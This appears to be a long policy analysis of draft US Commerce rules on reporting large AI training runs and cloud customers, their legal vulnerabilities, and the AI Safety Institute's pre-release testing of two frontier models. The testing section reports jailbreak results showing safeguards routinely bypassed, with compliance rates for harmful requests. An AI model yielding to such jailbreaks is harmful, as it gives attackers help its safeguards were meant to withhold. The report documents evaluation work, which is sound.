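American cloud companies would have had to report any deal with a foreign person that "results or could result" in training a large model with abilities useful for malicious cyber activity. A foreign person meant anyone who was not a US person, so the duty would have covered customers from Canada or France as well as China. Commerce's examples of malicious uses included finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing information, choosing targets and spreading disinformation.

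A cloud company cannot tell from a contract whether an untrained model will be good at hacking. Commerce therefore planned to publish technical conditions, possibly including an amount of computing power, and treat any model that met them as having such abilities. The draft did not specify an amount. Until Commerce chose one, the default under EO 14110 was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the order's conditions for reporting. A foreign run had to meet both parts of this test, whereas either a large run or a large cluster was enough to trigger the reporting rule.

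The draft's examples show how far the reporting duty reached. In one, a foreign company contracts to train a large model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In a third, an American company trains a model for a foreign client. The model is too small to report at first, but the deal becomes reportable when the company finds reason to believe, during training, that the model will meet the conditions.

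A provider could not have avoided the duty by deliberately ignoring the facts, because Commerce defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability and would have inferred that awareness from the avoidance. Under the "could result" standard, a provider would not have had to report every foreign customer with a large budget, but it would have found it hard to ignore one who reserved most of a very large cluster for a month.

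The provider would have had to file the report within 15 days of the deal or of learning about it. In some cases, that was much faster than the reporting rule. If a foreign company had signed a contract on 20 July for a run starting on 5 August, its American cloud provider would have had to report by 4 August, the day before training began. An American developer that planned the same run on the same day, on its own cluster, would not have had to notify BIS until 15 October. If the foreign company had rented through a foreign reseller, the American provider would have had 30 days from the deal, until 19 August, to pass the report on to Commerce.

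The report had to identify the customer and its ultimate owner, with the same contact and payment details as in the customer checks. It also had to give the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the kind of AI chip, and the measures protecting the weights. It had to disclose any security breach in the previous four years that had given someone unauthorized access to weights or source code. It did not have to include red-team results, which a cloud company would seldom have had, since it rents out the machines and does not necessarily see what the customer builds.

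Commerce estimated that a report would take a provider 20 minutes on average, which seems low for a form that asks about the customer's ownership and four years of security incidents. It expected its staff to handle 500 notifications under the whole rule, each taking two officials ten hours, for a total of 10,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for five people. At the hourly rate in the draft, this would have cost about $1.02 million, but Commerce gave the total as $409,200. The error is minor, but it understates the cost of the staff needed to read the reports, and the rule could not work without them.

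### Powers to restrict customers and countries

The cloud rule would have let the commerce secretary forbid providers to serve certain customers, or attach conditions to their service. These limits could have applied to a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering them for such use. They could also have applied to customers in a country where a significant number of people did either.

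Before imposing a restriction, the secretary would have had to consult other departments and consider the harm to American providers and legitimate business. A restriction would have lapsed after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. The draft was inconsistent about when a restriction would start. Commerce wrote in the introduction that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication, but the proposed text gave providers at least 180 days to act on it, long enough for a month-long training run to finish first.

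Commerce could have imposed a restriction for malicious use of American cloud services, but not just for training a very powerful model. If it had received a report about a foreign developer with no record of hacking, it could have given the provider 15 days to supply more information. It could also have recommended precautions or reviewed the deal under an existing procedure that let it prohibit certain technology transactions. That procedure was the closest either draft came to a way of stopping a particular training run, and it applied only to dealings with foreigners.

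Violating the cloud rule would have carried a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a large training contract, twice the value could have been many millions of dollars. Willful violators would have faced fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS's proposed section for the reporting rule set no penalties of its own.

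### What officials would have known and what they could have done

Without the two rules, officials relied on the 2024 survey, voluntary disclosures from developers and public information. With both rules in force, they would have had a regularly updated account of large training runs by American developers and by foreign customers of American clouds. American developers would also have reported who held their models' weights and which dangers they had tested for. Officials could then have compared companies' precautions, which no single developer could do and which voluntary disclosures allow only in part.

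BIS could have used companies' reports on clusters to check their reports on models. If a company had acquired a cluster able to perform 10²⁶ operations in a month but reported no large training run for a year, BIS could have asked why. The company might have been renting the machines to others or using them to serve existing customers. BIS would have had few other ways to verify the answers, because the draft required no outside audit. The Defense Production Act also lets the government inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but BIS included neither in the proposed reporting procedure.

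The rules would have left large parts of the field unreported. Chinese companies training models in China, on their own computers or on ones rented from a Chinese cloud company, would not have reported to the US government. The reporting rule would also have excluded models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable they were. This exclusion would have mattered more as developers learned to get better results from the same computing power. BIS could have lowered the threshold, but it would first have had to learn from other sources that smaller models had become dangerous, because the reports would not have covered them.

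Neither draft required a company to announce a release, report an accident promptly or give government testers access to a model. BIS would have learned of an accident inside a company only if it asked a question that covered it, and the answer might not have been due for months. For officials who wanted to know what a developer was doing with a model before its public release, these omissions were more serious than the gap in the filing schedule, because better filing dates would not have fixed them.

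Officials would also have had little power to act on what they learned, because the draft gave BIS no authority to order a developer to retrain a model, add a safeguard or wait. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it wanted the information partly to decide whether the government should stimulate the development of particular models, which models were secure enough for defense products, and whether the country needed to invest in countering dangerous abilities or preventing the theft of models. These are decisions about the government's own spending and purchases.

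If a developer's answers had shown that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, BIS could have demanded clarification within seven days, warned the White House and urged the company to let the AI Safety Institute test the model. A call from the commerce secretary would have mattered to a company that wanted government contracts or help with permits for data centers. But neither draft would have prevented the company from releasing the model immediately.

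## Whether the rules would have been finished and upheld in court

The reporting rule and the cloud rule were still drafts, which bind nobody. They would have mattered only if Harris's officials had finished them and then defended them against lawsuits and a probably Republican Senate. Another Commerce rule gives some idea of how long finishing them would have taken. In September 2024, the month it proposed the reporting rule, Commerce also proposed a rule to keep Chinese and Russian technology out of internet-connected cars, and it finished that rule about four months later.

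### How fast Commerce worked

The table compares the two AI drafts with two other Commerce rules on technology and national security.

| Rule | Proposed or interim version | Final version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vehicles | September 2024 | 14 January 2025 | About 4 months |
| Supply-chain reviews | 19 January 2021 (interim) | 6 December 2024 | Over 46 months |
| Cloud rule | 29 January 2024 | None by 20 January 2025 | Almost 12 months, unfinished |
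| Reporting rule | 11 September 2024 | None by 20 January 2025 | Over 4 months, unfinished |

The supply-chain rule lets Commerce review and block technology deals involving countries it regards as adversaries. Trump's officials issued it as an interim final rule on the last full day of his first term, and it took effect in March 2021. Biden's officials kept it and had little reason to hurry the final version, because the interim one was already in effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock*, a law firm's review of BIS's last months under Biden, most of the changes in the final version clarified definitions and the review timetable. The 46 months between the two versions are therefore a poor guide to how long an urgent rule takes.

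The car rule is a better comparison. Commerce asked for early comments on the idea around the end of February 2024 and finished the rule in less than a year. It was also harder to write than the reporting rule, which was a single new section covering 15 companies at most. For the car rule, Commerce had to work through the supply chains of an entire industry and phase in restrictions on software from the 2027 model year and on hardware from 2030.

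The cloud rule has a worse record because the small office responsible for both rules put the car rule first. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a law firm's alert from that February, reported that the office had just received its first executive director and that Commerce had struggled to finish rules of this kind. The firm still expected a final cloud rule within months. Comments closed on 29 April, 190 days before the election. The office used that time to propose the car rule, so the cloud rule had fallen behind a newer project before the election was decided. After the election, the office finished the car and supply-chain rules, and on 3 January 2025 it began work on drones.

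The same test would be unfair to the reporting rule, since comments on it closed only 25 days before the election. If Harris had won, BIS could have read the comments over the winter and published a final rule in the spring or summer of 2025. Major additions would have taken longer, because courts expect agencies to let the public comment on anything important in a final rule. BIS could probably have set an earlier deadline for test results in the final rule, but a new duty to give government testers access to a model would have needed another proposal and round of comments.

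### The drafts since January 2025

No final version of either AI draft is known as of October 2026. It is unclear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn them, still lists them as pending or has left them dormant. The Trump administration's first published list of planned rules included a replacement for Biden's framework on chip exports, according to Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*. The law firm mentioned neither AI draft, but it had no particular reason to in an article about export controls.

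A draft rule does not bind companies in any of these cases. The difference would matter to a later administration that wanted to revive the rules. It could try to finalize a dormant draft without proposing it again, but the comments from 2024 would be badly out of date and a court might well object. The cloud rule would be easier to revive because its customer checks come from Trump's own order of January 2021, which he did not cancel when he revoked EO 14110.

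### What BIS finished in its last months

ArentFox Schiff's review lists at least eleven final or interim final rules that BIS issued from September 2024 to January 2025, some of them hundreds of pages long. They covered quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, spacecraft and laboratory instruments, among other things.

The most ambitious was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI diffusion rule, which BIS published as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025. Exporters would have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any country in the world. The terms depended on the destination:

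- A group of 18 allied countries, including the United States itself, had exceptions and easier reviews.
- China and other countries of concern had no share in the new allowances.
- Every other country had an allocation, measured in total computing power.

Data center operators could also apply for a standing authorization, which would have spared them a separate license for each shipment.

The rule also controlled the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Sending these weights abroad required a license if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more, with some exceptions for allies. The reporting rule had almost exactly the same threshold. BIS had therefore finished a rule on where companies could send the weights of their largest models before it finished the rule requiring them to report that they were training such models. The diffusion rule was no substitute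 for the reporting rule, because a developer that kept its weights in the United States didn't need a license.

Companies had to comply with most of the diffusion rule by 15 May 2025, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office. On 13 May, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

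BIS managed to write the diffusion rule, so it could also have finished the reporting rule, which took up six pages of the Federal Register. It didn't, partly for procedural reasons. Congress has exempted export controls from the usual comment procedure and from most court review, so BIS could issue the diffusion rule without proposing it first. The reporting rule fell under the Defense Production Act, and rules under that act normally need a comment period. Politics also mattered after the election, because controls aimed at China had some chance of surviving under Trump, while the reporting rule carried out an order he had promised to revoke.

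Under Harris, that second reason would have disappeared, but export controls would probably still have come first. BIS would have spent much of 2025 answering comments on the diffusion rule, handling license applications for chip exports worldwide, and tracking each country's allocation. The reporting rule would have needed the same senior officials and lawyers, which might have delayed it by several months.

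### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

The reporting rule rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. As quoted by BIS in the Federal Register, the section lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. This power "includes" collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 executive order delegated the power to Commerce, which delegated it to BIS, so the delegation did not depend on EO 14110.

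A company challenging the rule would have started with those studies. BIS normally assesses one industry at a time, often at the request of the Pentagon or another agency, by asking about jobs, suppliers, finances and production. But the reporting rule had no end date and asked whether a company's product was dangerous. The company would have argued that Congress gave the president a way to find out what industry could supply in a crisis, and that BIS was turning it into permanent safety regulation. It could have quoted BIS's statement that it needed an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry.

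BIS had a good reply to the objection that the law allowed only single surveys, not a permanent reporting requirement. The word "includes" introduces an example of what the power covers, and the section separately mentions reports and record-keeping. It would be odd for Congress to grant a power to demand reports by regulation if it had meant only single surveys. BIS also argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software were already using AI, and that the government had to know which models were reliable and secure enough for defense products. A single study of such a fast-moving industry would soon be out of date.

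The company has a stronger argument about subject matter. Questions about computing clusters, training plans and the security of weights fit well under a law about industrial capacity. Questions about test results on whether a model could help terrorists obtain a biological weapon fit less well, though the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security. A judge might have upheld the first group of questions and struck down the second. The company could also have cited *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court found that Commerce's official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived. BIS took its questions from an order mainly about AI safety, which would have made its national defense justification look less convincing.

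The Supreme Court had made such cases harder for agencies to win in June 2024. For forty years judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. BIS would have had to persuade the judge that its reading of section 705 was the best one, not merely a reasonable one.

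But the court accepted that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, for example with the word "appropriate". The judge then decides where that discretion ends and whether the agency has explained itself properly. Section 705 contains both "appropriate" and "in his discretion". *Loper Bright* would therefore have mattered most in deciding whether safety reports help to administer the act at all, and much less in deciding how often BIS could ask for them.

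The company might also have argued that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, a principle the Supreme Court has used against several large regulations. This argument would have been hard to make against a rule that only required a few large companies to submit reports.

The reporting requirement also had a procedural weakness. Nobody can be penalized for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid approval number from the White House budget office, and BIS planned to reuse the number from its industry surveys. If a court had decided that permanent AI reports needed their own approval, BIS could have applied for one, but might have had to stop collecting reports in the meantime.

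If BIS had lost in court, it could still have gone back to separate surveys like the one it sent in January 2024.

### The act's expiry date

Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that never expire, and section 705 is not among them. The recent dates are:

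- 30 September 2025: most of the act's powers expire, and a government shutdown begins.
- November 2025: Congress renews the act until 30 January 2026.
- December 2025: the annual defense authorization act extends it to September 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.
- Early September 2026: Trump signs a stopgap funding law that also extends the act. Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, set the new date at 11 December 2026, which is also when the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* says the signed law runs out.

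If the reporting rule had been in force and the same lapse had happened under Harris, the 15 October 2025 deadline for notices would have fallen during that lapse. BIS could still have asked for the notices, but it would have had trouble forcing a company to submit them.

The lapse does not show that Congress wanted to end the act. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* describes a continuing debate over the act's scope, but both chambers had passed renewals. During the shutdown, the legal blog Inside Government Contracts reported that the Senate had passed a bipartisan renewal in its defense bill and the House a temporary one in its funding bill, though neither had become law. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill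 would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. The current maximum is tiny for a company that can afford to train a model above the reporting threshold.

Those votes took place under a Republican president, and Republicans would have trusted Harris less with the same powers. They could have renewed the act with a clause forbidding its use for AI reports instead of letting it lapse, which would have disrupted military contracts. Members of the 2023–2024 Congress introduced bills to forbid its use for electric vehicles and solar panels. Harris would have been reluctant to veto a renewal that the Pentagon needed.

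### Emergency powers and the cloud rule

The cloud rule relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the law lets the government regulate many transactions in which foreigners have an interest and require records and reports about them. In 2015 President Obama declared such an emergency over foreign hacking, and later presidents have renewed it each year.

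Trump's EO 13984 based the customer checks on that emergency, so unlike the AI reports, they did not depend on EO 14110. Harris would have kept both orders, but the separate basis would still have helped her, because a court could have struck down the AI reporting requirement and left the customer checks in place.

The customer checks would have been fairly safe in court. They concerned foreign customers, computers that hackers rent, and records of who rented them, all close to the purpose of the emergency. Providers would also have had to ask American customers for enough information to establish that they were American, but it is hard to see how else providers could have identified the foreign ones.

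The AI reports were more open to legal challenge because a large model has many uses besides hacking. If Commerce had defined reportable models by computing power alone, a provider could have argued that the reports had little to do with the emergency. A provider might also have cited the law's exemption for informational materials, which federal judges used in 2020 to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok. That argument would have been weaker here because Commerce would have been requiring reports of computer rentals without restricting what anyone could publish.

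The bigger problem was how much work Commerce had left. It still had to publish its technical conditions for reportable models, and Gibson Dunn could not tell whether it would do so in a proposal or a final decision. A proposal would have required another round of comments before Commerce could apply its own conditions.

### What a hostile Congress could have done

A disapproval resolution would have posed little threat to the rules, because Harris could have vetoed it. Republicans could not have started the fast-track procedure for one until Commerce adopted a final rule. GAO decided in 2024 that draft guidance from NIST did not count, because NIST was still asking for comments and planned to revise it. Harris could also have vetoed a congressional resolution to end a national emergency.

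Spending bills were a greater threat to the reporting rule. In September 2025 and again in January 2026, the Defense Production Act and much of the government's funding were due to run out on the same day. Republicans could have demanded a clause against the rule in negotiations over either one, while Harris would have been trying to prevent or end a shutdown. The next such date is 11 December 2026, and The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expects policy clauses to be among the disputes.

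The cloud rule would have been a less attractive target for Republicans because Trump had ordered its customer checks, which applied to foreigners, some of them Chinese. American cloud companies might still have complained about the cost, and members of both parties would have listened.

### How likely each rule was

These are the author's own estimates for a Harris administration. Each of the first three rows is conditional on the rule having passed the stages above it, and the last row is the product of those three.

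| By October 2026 | Reporting rule | Cloud rule |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce issues a final rule, including AI reports | 75% | 55% |
| No court has blocked it | 85% | 90% |
| Congress has not blocked it | 80% | 90% |
| The rule is in force | About 51% | About 45% |

The reporting rule has the better chance of being finished because it was short, BIS had already received comments, and the agency had shown that it could work quickly. The estimate is no higher than 75 percent because export controls would have competed for staff and Harris would probably have cared more about everyday harms. The estimate for the cloud rule is only 55 percent because Commerce had already let it wait through most of 2024. The estimates that the rules would survive in court are fairly high partly because a rule published in the summer of 2025 might not have reached an appeals court by October 2026.

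Commerce would have had to publish the final cloud rule by October 2025 to give companies a full year to comply and have its customer checks fully in force by October 2026. The chance of that is perhaps 30 percent. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of the two rules would have been at least partly in force by October 2026.

The 80 percent chance that the reporting rule would have survived Congress is the figure most open to dispute. That estimate is based on the assumption that Republicans would usually have had bigger demands in a budget fight than stopping 15 companies from filing reports. If they had made the rule a priority, Harris would probably have given way. With a 50 percent chance of surviving Congress, the rule's overall odds would fall from 51 percent to about 32 percent.

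## What the AI Safety Institute's testing record shows about expansion

Commerce would have learned which large models were coming under the two draft rules, but neither rule would have required developers to let officials test a model before release. A Harris administration would have depended on the AI Safety Institute and the companies' consent for that testing. By 20 January 2025 the institute had published the results of two such tests, both conducted jointly with UK AISI. They are a small sample, but they give a fair idea of what the institute could do on about $10 million and which of its limits more money would have removed.

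### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 29 August 2024, ten months after Biden signed EO 14110, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said were "just the start". NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

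The announcement mentioned no minimum period for testing and no duty for a company to wait for the results or act on them. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only developers with such agreements when Biden left office. The British were slightly ahead, having already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024 and shared their results with the Americans.

### Two tests in autumn 2024

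Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, 54 days after the announcement. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 5 December. In both cases the two institutes gave the developer their findings before the release, then published them 28 days after release for Sonnet and 13 days after for o1. OpenAI (2024) published its own system card, a developer's account of a model's risks and tests, on the day o1 came out, and this was the only account available to anyone deciding that week whether to use the model.

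The institutes said they had access for "a limited period" but did not say how many days. If access to Sonnet began only after the agreement, it lasted less than eight weeks, and probably much less, because Anthropic first had to finish a version worth testing.

The US and UK institutes each ran their own tests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four subjects: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards, the protections meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests. The o1 test covered only the first three. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the version of o1 they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public one, which may be why they left safeguards out.

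The testers asked the models multiple-choice questions, had experts probe some of their abilities by hand, and ran the models as agents. In an agent test, the model receives a task and a list of software tools and proposes a command. The testers' software carries out the command on an isolated virtual machine and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. Staff did a trial run first to find faults that made a model look weaker than it was, fixed what they could, and then ran the full set. With o1 this took two rounds, because the model kept making mistakes in calling tools and formatting its answers.

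Specialists from other agencies also helped the institute test o1. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, those from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and those from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

### What the testers found

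The table gives the main scores, each next to the best score among the other models in the same test.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
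| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the third row, 100 percent means the greatest improvement humans had achieved. The British hacking score for o1 comes from the technical report. NIST's web summary lists it as 36 percent, which appears to be a mistake. If that figure were correct, o1 would be ten points below the best rival instead of level with it.

Most of the differences are too small to mean much. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 public hacking challenges and the best rival solved 14. With so few tasks, the standard error of Sonnet's score is roughly:

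√(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.074, or about 7 percentage points.

The scores also depended on how the testers set up each model. In October, Sonnet scored 57 percent at improving machine-learning models. In December, the institutes compared o1 with a group of models that included Sonnet, and the best of that group scored only 49 percent on that test. If the US institute included Sonnet in that test, its score fell by at least eight points in about two months, although the model had not changed.

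The clearest difference was in hacking, where o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that no other model did. Otherwise the institutes found o1 largely on a par with models already on the market.

In biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical laboratory research. Without outside tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts in every category tested except reading tables in research papers. With software for analyzing DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about such sequences. Tools also improved o1's results. UK AISI tested biology too but did not publish its findings, so the public record has the least information about the danger that officials probably worried about most.

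The worst results concerned Sonnet's safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. When US AISI made harmful requests without a jailbreak, 98 percent of the answers got the lowest score for helpfulness. With each of four jailbreaks, at least half of the answers scored four or five out of five. UK AISI reused a jailbreak it had developed against the previous Sonnet. On one set of harmful requests, the new model complied 77.8 percent of the time on the first attempt, and with 97.8 percent of the requests at least once in five attempts. A different attack, aimed at agents, raised compliance on another set from 12.9 to 84.4 percent.

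The testers had not tuned any of the British attacks to the new model. A determined attacker with more time would presumably have done better.

### Whether a test changed a release

Neither test is known to have changed a release. Anthropic released Sonnet even though both institutes could routinely bypass its safeguards. It received their findings before the release, so it could have made changes without announcing them. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing as part of the company's work with outside experts.

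The Center for AI Policy saw "significant shortcomings" in the biology and safeguard results and thought they raised alarming questions. But there was a decent case for releasing the model. Broken safeguards matter less when the model's knowledge falls short of an expert's, and NIST noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. Keeping Sonnet off the market would have led anyone with bad intentions to use a rival product.

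The institutes also warned in both technical reports against treating the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". The findings were preliminary, covered a narrow range of subjects and applied only to the model versions tested. The institutes had also spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, so the models might have done better with more attempts.

A testing body that gives no verdict is easier for companies to accept, but it leaves the decision entirely to the developer. That did little harm in 2024, because neither test found a model that was clearly more dangerous than those already on sale. The record therefore can't show how the institute, the White House or a company would have responded to such a model.

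### The memorandum of October 2024

Two days after the Sonnet release, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. It made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after release. The institute was to lead unclassified testing for risks in hacking, biology, chemical weapons and autonomous behavior, while the Energy Department kept responsibility for nuclear risks. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding to the developer along with any recommendations for reducing the risk, but it had no power under the memorandum to require the developer to follow them.

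Most of the tasks had deadlines counted in days from 24 October 2024. Converted into dates, the main ones were:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | NSA is to have a way to run rapid classified tests of models' hacking abilities; the Energy Department is to seek the same for nuclear risks |
| 22 April 2025 | The institute is to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release and issue guidance for developers; the Energy Department is to complete a first nuclear evaluation |
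| 22 May 2025 | Agencies are to have a plan for classified tests on chemical and biological weapons |
| 21 July 2025 | The institute and the Energy Department are to send the president their first annual reports; a pilot project for classified chemical and biological testing is to begin |

The two-model target was modest, since the institute had only to "pursue" the tests, "subject to private sector cooperation". The o1 test counted, but the Sonnet test strictly did not, because it ended before Biden signed the memorandum. The institute therefore needed to test only one more model in the 92 days between the inauguration and the deadline, or none if the Sonnet test is counted.

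### What survived of it

Trump revoked EO 14110 on his first day in office but left NSM-25 formally in place for more than sixteen months. He replaced it on 5 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). By then every dated deadline in NSM-25's section on testing had passed, the last on 17 April 2026, and only the section's standing roles and annual reports remained.

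NSM-25's replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives no role to Commerce, NIST or CAISI. Presidential policy on national security therefore no longer provides for the institute to serve as point of contact, report annually to the president or lead unclassified testing. Some voluntary cooperation continues under other agencies. The defense, energy and intelligence chiefs and NSA are to form partnerships with willing companies, and these may include joint red-team exercises. NSA's director and the intelligence chief are to write standard testing methods. But the main purpose is now to protect American AI from theft and ensure that the government's own systems work, while NSM-25 also aimed to find out whether a commercial model could endanger the public.

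The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint is about testing models before release. CAISI continued this testing without the memorandum's backing, which suggests that the practice had little to do with party politics.

### What the schedule implied for 2025

A Harris administration would have kept NSM-25, so the memorandum's deadlines are among the firmest evidence of what would have happened. The institute would have had about a 90 percent chance of meeting the two-model target by 22 April 2025, since it had two willing companies and needed at most one more model. Its first annual report would have reached the president in the summer or autumn, though such reports often run late. Officials would have had to write down which models they had tested, which problems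 they had found and whether the developers' remedies had worked. NSM-25 also required other agencies to share their own test results with the institute within 30 days. By the end of 2025, the institute could have known more about frontier models than any other part of the government.

The target of two is a poor guide to how much the institute would have tested in a full year. It completed two tests in the 98 days between the agreements and the release of o1. At that rate it could have tested about seven models a year, if none needed much more work than o1.

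Demand for testing would soon have exceeded the institute's capacity. The institutes' list of comparison models shows that Anthropic and OpenAI released five models or new versions between 20 June and 5 December 2024, an average of one every six weeks. The agreements covered only "major" new models, which would have excluded some of these. But if Google, Meta and xAI had signed too, the institute would have faced perhaps a dozen major releases a year, some in the same week. It would then have had to skip some models or test them less thoroughly.

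More companies would probably have signed agreements with the institute under Harris. Even under Trump, it had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI by May 2026, so there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that under Harris it would have had agreements with at least four developers by then. The reporting rule could have helped the institute plan by giving Commerce months of notice before a large training run, though BIS would first have had to arrange to share that information with the institute.

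### Money

EO 14110 gave the institute work without funding it, and in early 2024 VentureBeat described it as an "unfunded mandate". That January four senators, two from each party, asked for $10 million to set it up, according to Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). In March Congress agreed to provide up to that amount. The request and its approval show that some Republicans supported the institute, at least at that level of funding.

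Biden then asked for much more. His fiscal year 2025 budget request included $65 million for Commerce's AI work, FedScoop reported. Akin Gump's *President Biden Unveils Key AI Priorities in FY 2025 Budget Request* puts the increase for NIST's tasks under EO 14110, which included the institute, at $47.7 million. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) gives $50 million for the institute alone. The figures overlap and don't quite match, but either of the last two is roughly five times the institute's budget at the time.

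House Republicans instead proposed $1.4 billion for all of NIST, 3 percent less than the year before and $83.5 million less than Biden wanted, according to Axios (2024). The Senate committee generally proposed more than the House for the science agencies, but still less than Biden requested, according to the Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024). Neither bill had become law by 20 January 2025. Late in 2024 the institute was still running on its original $10 million, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, and the bills to make it permanent contained no money. Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, told NOTUS that a bill was "just noise" without money.

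The institute also had to compete for money within NIST. In the same budget, NIST wanted $311.5 million for its buildings, about 63 percent of which fell short of federal standards, according to the National Academies. A NIST director with a fixed total would have found it hard to put AI testing ahead of fixing those buildings.

Harris would have sent Congress her first full budget in 2025, and there is no reason to think she would have asked for much less than Biden had. But the Senate, which would probably have been Republican, would have had to agree. In 2026 Congress was still giving the institute, by then called CAISI, $10 million a year. The Trump administration added a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology, which Harris's officials could also have used.

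The institute's yearly budget would most likely be between $15 million and $30 million by October 2026, counting loans and transfers. The chance of $50 million or more is about 15 percent. That chance would rise if an alarming test result or an accident frightened members of both parties, though money Congress approved in mid-2026 would have paid for almost no tests by October.

### Staff

The institute began with a small but capable staff. In April 2024, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named five new leaders, including Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. They joined Kelly and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, on a leadership team of seven.

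It is unclear how many people worked under them in January 2025, but the budget sets a rough limit. If a technical employee cost $250,000 a year including overhead, $10 million would have paid for 40 people and nothing else. After spending on computing, contractors and travel, 25 to 30 is more realistic. Some of those people would have been writing guidelines or dealing with foreign institutes.

The US institute relied on other people's material for much of its testing, which fits its size. Its hacking test was a public one from researchers at Stanford, its biology and machine-learning tests were also public, and one of the jailbreaks it used on Sonnet was British. Public tests are cheap and easy for others to check, but their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, in which case the score partly measures memory. UK AISI had developed 32 of its 47 hacking challenges privately.

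More staff would have helped most here. A team twice the size could have written its own tests in biology and hacking between releases instead of starting over when a developer offered a few weeks of access. It could also have retested models after release, as both institutes said they planned to. A Harris administration could probably have managed this with a yearly budget of about $20 million for the institute.

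### Classified testing

Some of the most useful expansion would not have needed the institute's money. Firstpost's *Anthropic working with US Department of Energy's nuclear specialists* (2024) reports that specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, were already red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in November 2024 to see whether it could leak nuclear information. The Center for AI Policy noted that Biden had requested $37 million for NNSA in the same budget. A Republican Senate would have been more comfortable funding AI tests at a nuclear weapons agency than at an institute with "safety" in its name.

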